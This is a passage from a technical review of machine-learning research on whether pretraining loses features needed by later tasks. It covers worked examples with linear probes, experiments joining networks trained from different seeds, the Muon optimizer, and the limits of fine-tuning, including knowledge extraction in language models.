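where every weight λ_j is positive and the weights add up to 1. The network receives each input without being told which task it came from. After pretraining on the mixture, the representation stays frozen and a linear probe trains on one of the tasks, P_i. The standard of comparison is again a network trained directly on P_i, and both have unlimited data. If the probe does worse, pretraining has failed to supply something that P_i needs, at least in a form that a linear classifier can use. These conditions are generous to pretraining, since practitioners often don't know how their task relates to the pretraining set.

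Yang and colleagues first show that a feature useful for one task is almost always relevant to the mixture as well. If a feature φ correlates with the label Y in P_i, then it also correlates with Y in the mixture, except for a set of weights so thin that random weights would never land in it. Their proof writes the covariance in the mixture as

Cov_mix(Y, φ) = λ₁Cov₁(Y, φ) + … + λ_kCov_k(Y, φ).

This sum is zero only if the other tasks exactly cancel the contribution of P_i. The formula omits a term that appears when the tasks differ in their average label and average feature value. The conclusion still holds with that term included, because the full expression is a quadratic polynomial in the weights and isn't zero when all the weight is on P_i. It can therefore be zero only on a set of weights with measure zero.

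A correlated feature can still be redundant, as shape is when color already determines the label. The argument therefore also assumes that training tends to keep only the features that reduce the loss, which Yang and colleagues call a sparsity bias. In what they describe as an oversimplified account of earlier theory, gradient descent with large steps adds and removes features somewhat at random, and those that lower the training error tend to stay. Weight decay has a similar effect in the inner layers, where it quickly prunes features that do little to reduce the error, although in the last layer it spreads the weight over all available features.

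Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with and without weight decay, and then trained a linear probe for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. With weight decay, the network scored 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and the probe scored 29.2% on CIFAR-100. Without it, the network's accuracy fell to 91.4% but the probe's rose to 49.7%. When they pretrained on CIFAR-100 and probed on CIFAR-10 instead, removing weight decay raised the probe's accuracy by only 3 points. Weight decay can thus greatly reduce a probe's accuracy on a new task when the pretraining labels are coarse. The experiment does not show whether weight decay removed features or just made them too weak for the probe to learn, as in the earlier two-unit example.

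### Four tasks and two features

Yang and colleagues illustrate the argument with a network that can compute only two features, φ₁ and φ₂. Every example is one of four points, and each task contains three of them. The table shows each point's frequency in each task and its weight in a mixture with weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Point (φ₁, φ₂) | Label | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mixture |
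|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, 0) | +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.325 |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.175 |
| (0, +1) | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.275 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.225 |

For example, the point (+1, 0) has weight 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.325. As the proposition predicts, both features correlate with the label in the mixture, with covariances of 0.15 for φ₁ and −0.05 for φ₂.

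The two positive points lie at opposite corners of a square and the two negative points at the other corners, so no straight line separates the classes. A line can classify any three of these points correctly, so the best linear classifier misclassifies only the point with the least weight, (−1, 0), for an error of 17.5% on the mixture. It can do this using only φ₁, by outputting +1 when φ₁ exceeds 0.5 and −1 otherwise. A network with a sparsity bias would therefore keep φ₁ and drop φ₂.

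Suppose we freeze φ₁ and train a probe on each task. φ₁ already solves task 1. In task 2, the positive examples have φ₁ = −1 and the negative ones have φ₁ = 0, so the probe succeeds by reversing the sign. In tasks 3 and 4, the positive examples have φ₁ = +1 or −1 and the negative ones have φ₁ = 0, so no single threshold can separate them, and the best probe gets 25% of the examples wrong. A network trained directly on either of these two tasks would use φ₂ and make no errors.

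The balance of the mixture determines which tasks have the 25% error. If the weights were 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, the point with the least weight would be (0, −1), the network would keep φ₂, and tasks 1 and 2 would have that error.

### Lost access and lost information

The example proves less than the name "information saturation" suggests. The frozen representation still contains everything needed to predict the labels, but a linear classifier cannot extract it. The absolute value of φ₁ is 1 for every positive example and 0 for every negative one, so |φ₁| > 0.5 solves all four tasks. A small network with two ReLU units could compute |φ₁|, since |φ₁| = ReLU(φ₁) + ReLU(−φ₁).

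This kind of loss occurs in practice. *Effective Graph Neural Representation of Chain Architectures of Block Copolymers* (2026) describes an encoder pretrained to predict one quantity related to the stability of chain-like molecules, then reused to predict another. The frozen representation contained information about the new quantity, but a linear head did not extract all of it. Pretraining helped when labels were scarce but did not improve the best accuracy attainable with all 80,000 labeled structures.

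*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) has a contrasting case, in which a representation loses information about its own training labels. A network compressed each input into a single noisy number and was trained with the hinge loss, which doesn't reward accurate estimates of how likely each class is. The later task used the same inputs and labels but scored the predicted probabilities. Classifiers using the frozen number were as accurate as those using the full input, but their probability estimates were worse, by an amount that closely matched the label information the number had lost. A nonlinear probe can't recover the lost information, and including the later task's data in pretraining doesn't prevent the problem when the pretraining loss doesn't reward what that task needs. However, producing the effect this cleanly took a severe bottleneck.

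Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear boundary would solve their four tasks, but they exclude it because they set aside all solutions with zero training error. With unlimited data, such a solution also makes no errors on new data, which leaves no failure of transfer to a component task to study. This reasoning is sound within its limits, because a linear classifier that makes no errors on the mixture also makes none on any task within it, so a probe can't fail.

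The exclusion is harder to defend in this example. The labels contain no noise, and the remaining 17.5% error exists only because the network is restricted to computing φ₁ and φ₂. An ordinary deep network could learn |φ₁| as a separate feature, and a bias toward few features would favor it, since that one feature is enough for the task. Yang and colleagues also cite neural collapse to support the assumption that the network will learn φ₁ and φ₂. But researchers observed neural collapse in networks trained well past the point of fitting their training examples, which is the regime that the argument excludes.

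The conclusion also depends on measuring performance by the number of errors. Networks usually minimize cross-entropy, and by that measure φ₂ isn't quite redundant. The linear classifier with the lowest cross-entropy on the mixture gives φ₁ a weight of 0.65 and φ₂ a weight of −0.19. Its loss is 0.667, compared with 0.669 for the best classifier that uses φ₁ alone. Minimizing cross-entropy would therefore favor keeping φ₂, but only very weakly, and the outcome would depend on how strong the sparsity bias is, which the theory doesn't quantify.

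The worry is plausible even without these special assumptions. If a classifier makes errors on a fraction e of the pretraining mixture, its error on a task that makes up a fraction λ of the mixture can be as high as e/λ, up to 100%. It can fail completely on a task that makes up 1% of the data while adding only one percentage point to its total error. Real pretraining always leaves some error, so the lack of a feature needed for only a small part of the data can easily go unnoticed. In this case the network misses the feature because the task is rare, and more training or a larger network might well fix the problem.

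### Joining networks trained from different seeds

Yang and colleagues rely on published evidence that real networks miss features, including accuracy gaps that remain after last-layer retraining and genomic models that perform worse than supervised baselines. The most informative experiments are by Zhang and Bottou, who trained the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the images, among other things.

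Their framework defines the value of a representation Φ on a distribution P by the lowest loss that a linear classifier can reach with it:

C_P(Φ) = min over w of E_P[ℓ(wᵀΦ(x), y)].

Here w is the classifier's weights and ℓ is the loss on one example. One representation adds information to another if joining the two lowers this value. If two training runs each reach the best possible loss on P, joining their representations can't lower it further, but it can lower the loss on a new distribution Q. Suppose one network has learned to recognize triangles by their red color and another by their three corners. Joining their representations gains nothing while all triangles are red, but if the colors change, the joined representation still works and the first network's does not.

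To test this, Zhang and Bottou trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and joined their final layers into one long representation. They compared it with wider networks and with four ResNet-50s trained together as a single network. The table gives accuracy in percent on the downstream task, iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs labeled by species.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Inputs to the probe | ImageNet | iNaturalist, frozen | iNaturalist, fine-tuned |
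|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 2,048 | 75.58 | 37.91 | 64.19 |
| Twice as wide | 93.9 | 4,096 | 77.58 | 37.34 | 66.72 |
| Four times as wide | 375 | 8,192 | 78.46 | 38.71 | 66.99 |
| Four trained as one network | 94 | 8,192 | 75.62 | 41.89 | 61.58 |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 94 | 8,192 | 78.15 | 46.55 | 64.54 |
| Ten trained separately, then joined | 235 | 20,480 | 78.36 | 49.65 | 64.39 |

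With frozen features, four separately trained networks joined together scored 46.55% on iNaturalist, while a single network of nearly the same total size scored 37.34%. On ImageNet the difference was only 0.57 points. Joining removed about 15% of the single network's errors on iNaturalist, 20% on CIFAR-100 and 2.5% on ImageNet. Making a single network larger did almost nothing for iNaturalist, even at 16 times the parameters of a ResNet-50. Joining also helped with the deeper ResNet-152, where two joined networks scored 45.42% and one scored 39.70%.

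These tests don't exactly match the theory's setting, because none of the downstream datasets is a component of ImageNet. The gains show that separate runs produce representations that differ in how useful they are for new data, but not that a network misses features needed for part of its own training data.

### More features or more inputs

A probe with 8,192 inputs can fit the data in more ways than one with 2,048, whatever the inputs represent. The four ResNet-50s trained as one network provided 8,192 inputs and scored 41.89%, about 4 points more than one ResNet-50. Joining separately trained networks added 8.6 points, so as a rough estimate, the extra inputs might account for nearly half of that gain. Their share may be smaller, because the network four times as wide also provides 8,192 inputs and improved on a ResNet-50 by less than 1 point.

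Neither comparison is a perfect control. In the four networks trained together, a linear classifier on one branch alone reached 74.33% accuracy on the ImageNet training images, while classifiers on the others reached 9.25%, 0.96% and 0.40%. We would expect this from gradient starvation, but it also means that most of the 8,192 inputs came from branches that had learned very little.

Distillation removes the difference in input size. Zhang and Bottou trained one new network to reproduce the outputs of several others, so that its single representation had to support all of them. They tested it on few-shot tasks, in which a classifier learns to distinguish five unfamiliar classes using one labeled image of each. On a set of bird photographs, one ResNet-18 scored 63.4%, five joined ResNet-18s scored 67.0%, and one ResNet-18 distilled from five scored 71.0%. The number of probe inputs can't explain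 the distilled network's improvement, but some of it may come from distillation itself, since a trained network's outputs are a richer target than plain labels.

These experiments don't rule out another explanation. Separately trained networks might all compute the same features but with different errors, and joining the networks would then average out the errors. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, improve accuracy partly for this reason. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to find a specific feature, such as beak shape, that probes can decode from one network but not from another. The reported accuracies don't identify any such feature.

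Joining separately trained networks helps less consistently when pretraining uses no labels. SwAV trains a network to give related outputs for different versions of an image. With frozen features, one SwAV network twice as wide as a ResNet-50 scored 47.55% on iNaturalist, and five joined ResNet-50s with somewhat more parameters scored 49.12%. The gap is only 1.6 points, mainly because width alone helped much more than it did in supervised training. With SimSiam, another label-free method, the result reversed. Four ResNet-18s pretrained as one network on CIFAR-10 scored 64.42% on CIFAR-100, while four trained separately scored 63.06%. A single training run can therefore accumulate varied features under some objectives, which is evidence against a limit that applies to deep learning in general.

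### The same training budget

Joining four networks quadruples the pretraining compute, so Yang and colleagues also ran a version that divides a fixed number of training steps among several ResNet-50s. Each group received 400,000 steps in total, compared with 450,000 for the single network.

| Networks × steps each | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 450,000 | 78.4 | 33.7 | 71.0 |
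| 2 × 200,000 | 78.5 | 40.4 | 74.2 |
| 4 × 100,000 | 78.3 | 42.9 | 76.8 |
| 5 × 80,000 | 77.8 | 46.2 | 77.1 |

Probe accuracy on iNaturalist rose from 33.7% to 46.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly. Yang and colleagues present these richer representations as free, and they do require no extra pretraining steps. But five networks need five times as much computation as one for each new image, and the probe has five times as many inputs.

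The comparison changes the length of training as well as the number of networks. Kleinman et al. and Xue et al. saw features become less decodable late in training, so a single network stopped after 80,000 steps might already transfer better than the same network after 450,000. The published comparison doesn't include a single network trained for only 80,000 steps, so the 12.5-point gain combines the effects of different seeds, shorter runs and a larger probe.

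Zhang and Bottou looked for features that appear and disappear during a single training run. They trained a ResNet-18 with an unusually large step size, saved five copies at regular intervals, and joined them. On the bird task with one labeled image per class, the best single copy scored 59.7%, the five joined copies scored 72.6%, and a single network distilled from them scored about 68%. They conclude that training discovers diverse features and then abandons them. But the large step size also makes each copy noisier, and even the best copy did worse than an ordinary ResNet-18 (63.4%), so part of the gain probably comes from averaging out noise.

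Recordings of electrical brain activity provide clearer evidence that a network can learn features and then lose most of their benefit once its objective stops rewarding them. *Promises & Perils of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compares encoders trained only to reconstruct the signal with encoders that also learned a labeled task at first. It measures task performance by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On one dataset, a readout trained on few labels scored 0.059 with the reconstruction-only encoder and 0.300 with the other. When supervision stopped and reconstruction continued until the encoder had processed three times as many examples, the higher score fell to 0.090. With continued supervision, it fell only to 0.223.

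### What remains after fine-tuning

Most of the advantage of joined networks disappears when all the weights can change. Fine-tuning on iNaturalist raised the accuracy of a single ResNet-50 from 37.91% to 64.19%, a far larger gain than joining ten networks produced. Fine-tuning the four joined networks together gave 64.54%, almost the same as one network and below the 66.72% for the wide network of equal size. When the downstream task has plenty of data, fine-tuning can build much of what the frozen representation lacks, and starting with a richer representation makes little difference.

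Zhang and Bottou suggest instead that fine-tuning the joined networks together, which is another single training run, prunes the rich representation just as pretraining would. Their alternative, two-stage fine-tuning, fine-tunes each network separately, joins them, and then trains only a final classifier. It scored 68.42%, 1.7 points higher than the wide network. On CIFAR-100 it scored 88.00%, compared with 87.13% for the wide network.

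The remaining advantage fits their interpretation, but a simpler explanation is that it could come from having several fine-tuning runs, even if each pretrained network had all the features it needed. An ensemble of the separately fine-tuned networks did almost as well as two-stage fine-tuning. A distilled ResNet-50 also did no better than an ordinary one after fine-tuning (64.17% versus 64.19% on iNaturalist). So the evidence for missing features is much stronger for frozen representations than for fine-tuned networks.

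### Other ways to get more varied features

Changing the seed leaves the variety of features to chance. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (Zhang, Bottou and David Lopez-Paz, 2022) introduced a more deliberate method called Bonsai. Bonsai trains in successive episodes, and in each new episode the training objective prevents the network from using the features from earlier episodes. If the first episode finds color, the next has to find something else that predicts the label. A final network then learns from all the episodes by distillation.

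Zhang and Bottou compared Bonsai with their own method on images of tumors from several hospitals, testing on a hospital absent from training. Accuracy with an ordinary pretrained representation averaged 66.6% and varied widely between runs. Their method raised it to 76.5% by joining 20 networks, while Bonsai reached 78.2% after two discovery episodes. Forcing the episodes to differ therefore found useful features with far fewer training runs than changing the seed. Bonsai still requires several runs plus distillation, which can itself take a lot of compute. For their ImageNet networks, Zhang and Bottou used 270 epochs of distillation after pretraining each original network for 90.

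More detailed labels can have a similar effect in a single run. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization* proves, for a model in which examples contain common and rare features, that a network trained on coarse labels learns only the common features well. The network then classifies easy examples correctly but still has a substantial error rate on hard ones. With fine-grained labels, it also learns the rare features, and its error rate is small on both easy and hard examples. But someone has to supply the finer labels, and those labels have to mark distinctions that the later task will need.

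The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, costs much less to alter. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, compared Muon with two older optimizers, Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD moves the weights along the gradient, and Adam rescales each weight's step separately. Muon treats the gradient of a whole weight matrix as one object. It writes a running average of the gradient as

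M = UΣVᵀ,

where the columns of U and V are directions in the layer's output and input and the numbers in Σ are the strengths of the gradient along them. It then replaces all the nonzero strengths with 1 and updates the weights along UVᵀ. A direction with a weak gradient gets as large a step as one with a strong gradient, which might help features that would otherwise learn slowly.

To measure variety, Ruan and colleagues use the effective rank of a layer. If q_i is the share of the representation's total squared size that lies along its i-th principal direction, the effective rank is

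exp(−Σ q_i log q_i).

Effective rank equals 10 if ten directions share the total variance equally and approaches 1 if one direction dominates. The earlier two-unit representation, with variances of 1 and 0.01, has an effective rank of 1.06 even though it contains two independent features. In a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the effective rank averaged over layers was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. In GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, it was 16.00 with Muon and 11.12 with Adam.

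The gains in transfer were much smaller. Ruan and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen vision networks for four downstream datasets, using two architectures. Muon had the highest average accuracy in all eight cases, but its lead over the better of the other two optimizers averaged about 0.7 points. Its largest lead was on photographs of cars, where the vision transformer scored 46.4% with Muon and 44.8% with Adam, but the results with Adam varied by about 2 points between seeds.

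Effective rank is also a poor guide to which features transfer. The vision transformer trained with SGD had a higher effective rank than the one trained with Adam, yet it scored 4.4 points lower on cars and 2.4 points lower on food. One reason may be that Ruan and colleagues averaged each class's representations before measuring the vision transformer's rank. This removes the differences within a class, which Kornblith and colleagues' results suggest are important for transfer.

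Their theory shows how an optimizer can change the balance between features. Classes come in groups of n, such as breeds of dog, and each input has a part of strength a that its group shares and a part of strength b that is specific to the class. A linear classifier learns to separate both the groups and the classes within them. The ratio of the first separation to the second, as measured in its outputs, is

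√(1 + a²n/b²) for Muon and 1 + an/b for Adam.

With a = b and 100 classes per group, the ratio is about 10 for Muon and 101 for Adam, so relative to the distinctions between groups, Adam leaves the distinctions within a group about ten times weaker than Muon does. Ruan and colleagues prove that the lower ratio gives Muon a higher effective rank at the same training loss. A similar result holds for Muon against plain gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small. The theory concerns how strongly a network expresses features that the input already supplies, and it doesn't show that Adam causes any feature to go missing.

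The experiments matched the training budget, whereas the theorem matched the loss reached. Muon often trains faster, so its better transfer could partly reflect more progress on the pretraining task. Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of language models on three sets of instructions, using Adam in every case. On all three sets, models pretrained with Muon had lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. On one set, GPT-2's perplexity was 15.12 after Muon pretraining and 16.25 after Adam pretraining, with standard deviations of 0.58 and 0.77. The larger model, with 354 million parameters, showed smaller differences and had only one run per optimizer.

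Muon needs extra matrix calculations at each training step and a separately tuned learning rate, and Ruan and colleagues still used another optimizer for some of the parameters. Muon adds no computation when the finished network runs, so it requires far less computation than joining networks, but it has also shown a far smaller improvement on frozen image features.

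## What fine-tuning can restore

Most of the evidence for lost features comes from frozen networks, and full fine-tuning often removed most of the deficit. This makes the third premise of the 2020 suggestion, that adaptation with limited data does not restore lost features, the most doubtful. A linear probe cannot restore features because it leaves the representation unchanged. Retraining every weight on enough data can in principle restore any feature that the input contains and the architecture can compute. Where fine-tuning falls between these extremes depends on how far it moves the weights.

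### Small changes to the weights

Let w₀ stand for all the pretrained weights, including the classifier's, and w for the weights after fine-tuning. If the two are close, a first-order expansion describes the fine-tuned network well:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

For each weight, the gradient ∇f(x; w₀) contains the rate at which the output for input x changes with that weight. These rates depend on x and the pretrained weights, but not on w, so they act as fixed features. Fine-tuning only sets how much of each feature to add to the output, just as a probe sets how much of each unit to add. Yang and colleagues use this expansion to extend their argument from linear probes to fine-tuning.

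The extension is weaker than it looks, because the gradient features include much more than the last layer does. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its final layer but about 23.5 million weights, each of which contributes a gradient feature. Take a tiny network that receives an object's color c and shape s, each coded as +1 or −1, computes one hidden number h = ac + bs, and outputs vh. Suppose color pretraining ends with a = 1, b = 0 and v = 1. Then h = c, and no probe on h can recover the shape. But the derivative of the output with respect to b is vs = s, so shape is one of the gradient features, and fine-tuning can bring it into the output by raising b. A modest change to an earlier layer may therefore recover a feature that every probe on the last layer misses.

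Other features are out of reach of any small change. Suppose the new task is the exclusive-or of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1, and the network has two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3). The sum inside is never below 1, so both units are always on and the network is linear in its inputs. Its gradient features are linear too, and no weighted sum of them gives an exclusive-or. If the constant in one unit drops from 3 to 0, however, the network can compute

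½ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ½,

which is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The constant has to fall below 2 before the unit switches off for any input, and the expansion around the starting weights does not describe the network beyond that point.

Larger steps and longer training both take a network out of this range. More data usually does too, because the weights have to fit more examples. Yang and colleagues' argument therefore holds best for brief fine-tuning with small steps on a small dataset.

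### How long a weakened feature takes to return

Even when fine-tuning can reach a feature, it may be slow to restore it. Suppose shape reaches the output through two weights in successive layers, p and q, and the new task needs their product to be 1. The gradient on p is proportional to q, and the gradient on q is proportional to p, so neither weight changes if both are exactly zero, but both grow exponentially at first if they are small but nonzero. With squared error and very small steps, they take about 1.7 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 0.5 and about 6.4 units to grow from 0.001 to 0.5, so making both weights 100 times smaller makes relearning the feature take less than four times as long.

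The delay matters most if the network can fit the new labels some other way in the meantime. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such a case in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, using networks with 32 hidden units. The networks classified pictures of bugs by three binary features, such as whether the wings were round or double. Some networks first learned a rule based on one feature, and others first learned an exclusive-or of two. All then learned a new task in which one feature gives the right label for six of the eight possible bugs, but a network must combine features to get the other two right.

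To see how far pretraining had compressed the hidden layer, Rubruck and colleagues calculated the participation ratio,

(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th principal direction. Like effective rank, it measures roughly how many directions share the variance. It was 1.09 after one-feature pretraining and 2.93 after exclusive-or pretraining. On the new task, accuracy on the two exceptional bugs reached 70.8% by the end of training for networks with the one-feature history and 73.8% for the others.

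A curriculum that began with ordinary bugs and gradually added the exceptions raised test accuracy on the exceptions by 5.1 points after one-feature pretraining, but only 1.8 points after exclusive-or pretraining. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer at its random starting weights, so that pretraining could change only the output weights, the curriculum helped both groups about equally, by 11.1 and 11.3 points. Pretraining on a simple task therefore altered later learning only when the hidden layer could change. In a parallel experiment with 1,027 people, the curriculum also helped more after one-feature pretraining.

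The frozen version doesn't isolate compression as the cause, because the hidden layer also stayed fixed during the second task. The researchers also added strong noise to the hidden units, which makes a weakly represented feature harder to use, as in the earlier two-unit example. A loss of 3 points is small for a layer that had collapsed to almost one dimension, given that each network had only 240 examples to learn the second task from.

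### Partly trained networks as starting points

Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning*, compared frozen and fine-tuned networks from the same pretraining run. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, saved copies along the way and transferred them to handwritten digits. "Strong directions" are the largest principal directions of the final representation that together make up 80% of the sum of its singular values, and "weak directions" are the rest. With the full set of digits, the copies from epochs 5 and 200 had the following accuracies, in percent.

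| Network | All features | Strong directions only | Weak directions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs, frozen | 96.47 | 88.24 | 55.45 |
| 200 epochs, frozen | 88.47 | 58.74 | 71.28 |
| 5 epochs, fine-tuned | 99.30 | 99.26 | 27.77 |
| 200 epochs, fine-tuned | 99.46 | 99.08 | 54.69 |

With frozen features, the extra 195 epochs lowered accuracy by 8 points. They also moved much of the useful information about digits from the strong directions into the weak ones. Fine-tuning reversed this shift, and the strong directions alone then gave the fully trained network 99.08% accuracy. Here fine-tuning completely restored a weakened feature, or at least all of it that the task could use.

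The result held with only 100 images of each digit. The 5-epoch network was again the best frozen extractor, while later copies were more accurate after fine-tuning. But recognizing digits is easy, and 100 examples per class may not be enough for a subtler feature.

Deng and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in networks pretrained on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and nine downstream datasets. Frozen features usually worked best when taken from a middle epoch. After fine-tuning, accuracy generally rose with longer pretraining, though the last saved copy was not always the best. They suggest that the weak directions, which the network learns later, contribute more once the weights can change. The table is consistent with that, but it doesn't rule out that longer pretraining also improved the early layers. Either way, choosing a network by its frozen accuracy can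 mean fine-tuning the wrong one. They also tried three published scores for ranking pretrained networks without fine-tuning them, and these often correlated poorly with fine-tuned accuracy.

### Facts that fine-tuning could not extract

Fine-tuning can rebuild a digit feature because every image contains the digit. But a question such as "Which company did Anya Forger work for?" does not contain its answer, so a language model has to get it from its weights. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tested whether fine-tuning can make such stored facts accessible.

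Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. They wrote a short biography of each person that gave these six facts in six sentences, always in the same order. They then trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters from scratch on the biographies, going through them 540 times. The model learned to predict the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. Next, they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in the pretraining data.

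After full fine-tuning, the model answered nearly every question about the first half and almost none about the second. The best average test accuracy was 9.7%, mostly from birth dates, which always came right after the name. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes through the data, also failed. Low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction, failed too, so the problem is probably not that fine-tuning erased the facts.

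Varying the pretraining text helped. Test accuracy rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order. Varying only the wording gave 41%, and using five sentence orders with the same wording gave 70%.

Probing results suggest why the order matters so much. Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes to predict each fact at different points in the biography. When every person had one biography, a probe predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to infer the employer from the preceding facts, not from the name alone. With varied biographies, probes predicted all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

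The single-biography model lacked a feature that maps a name to an employer, because the preceding sentences already predicted the employer. This resembles the competition between color and shape as predictors of the same label. Fine-tuning could not supply this feature, because questions about Anya contain no information about anyone else's employer. The model could fit the fine-tuning questions by memorizing the answers for 50,000 people, without reorganizing what it had stored about the other 50,000.

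The result depended on when the model saw the questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the same questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly. This is strong evidence that early training can leave a network in a state that later training does not fix. But the facts in this experiment exist only in the weights, so the result is only weak evidence about whether fine-tuning can relearn a shape that is visible in the image.

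Later work indicates that the failure also occurs in larger models. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, another group confirmed the results on a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and their own follow-up found similar results with 20 million people and models of up to a billion parameters. A later study in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), estimates that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. By that measure, the 124-million-parameter model could store about 248 million bits. The six facts about each person take around 50 bits, or 5 million bits in all, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure.

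Varying the biographies of only some people raised accuracy even for people with a single biography. Real pretraining text describes well-known people in many ways, which may be why large commercial models can answer questions about facts they have read. A fact that appears in only one document, or in many copies of the same document, is more likely to be stored but inaccessible.

### Fine-tuning that damages good features

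Besides failing to restore a feature, fine-tuning can damage features that pretraining got right, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. A new output weight v multiplies h. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is 0 in every example. A linear probe keeps h as it is and learns v = 2, which is correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning changes both v and b₁, but b₂ stays at 1 because it gets no gradient when x₂ is 0. If v starts at 0 and the steps are very small, fine-tuning ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Their product is 2, so the network fits the training data perfectly. But for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it outputs 1.25 instead of 2.

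Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove for two-layer linear networks that, even with perfect pretrained features, fine-tuning from a random or zero output layer has some error on inputs outside the span of the training data. The error is present throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. A linear probe on the same perfect features makes no error. When the pretrained features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better than a linear probe on data like its training data, because it can correct the features for that data.

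Kumar and colleagues propose training a linear probe first, then fine-tuning all the weights with the probe as the output layer. In the example, v would start at 2, so the error would already be zero and fine-tuning would not change the weights. They tested the three methods on ten distribution shifts, with a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer pretrained by contrastive methods. The table gives average accuracies in percent.

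| Method | Data like the fine-tuning data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The gap was largest for networks that learned to classify sketches and then had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. The probe scored 79.7% and full fine-tuning scored 55.5%. Fine-tuning did better when the new data closely resembled the old, scoring 92.3% on a near-copy of the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 82.7% for the probe. It could also do better on shifted data when the pretrained features were poorer, which fits the theory.

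The experiments support the two-stage method more strongly than the exact mechanism proposed in the theory. In the theory, the features of inputs outside the span of the training data do not change at all, but in a test on animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the representations of shifted images nearly as far as those of images like the training data, with average distances of 0.0167 and 0.0188. With the two-stage method, both moved only about a twentieth to a fifteenth as far. The training sets had between 20,000 and over a million images, so small datasets do not explain these results. Fine-tuning was still less accurate than the probe, at 61.3% compared with 67.1%, even when the stopping point was chosen using the shifted test data.

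A linear probe can also beat fine-tuning without any distribution shift when there is very little data. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Kornblith and others, in which fine-tuning beat linear probes on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class, but could lose with fewer. A practitioner with a hundred shapes in ten classes would have only about ten examples per class. The third premise is most plausible in this range, but the probe is still limited by what the frozen features contain, and fine-tuning by what can be learned from so few examples.

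### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

Deng and colleagues found that longer pretraining usually helps after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report the opposite for OLMo-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. They fine-tuned saved copies of the model to follow instructions. Compared with the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall results fell to the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, even though Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each copy. They call the effect catastrophic overtraining.

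Before fine-tuning, the longer-trained copy was better on all the tasks Springer and colleagues evaluated, so the extra pretraining is unlikely to have removed the abilities those tasks require. They instead attribute the decline after fine-tuning to a growing sensitivity to changes in the weights. To test this, they trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity on ordinary web text. With enough noise, the perplexity of the altered models first fell with more pretraining and then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

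The theory behind this uses a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its task one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. A newly learned feature of strength σ reduces the squared error by σ². But noise in one layer now passes through the feature's weights in the other layer, which adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. The net change is

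(2dγ² − σ)σ.

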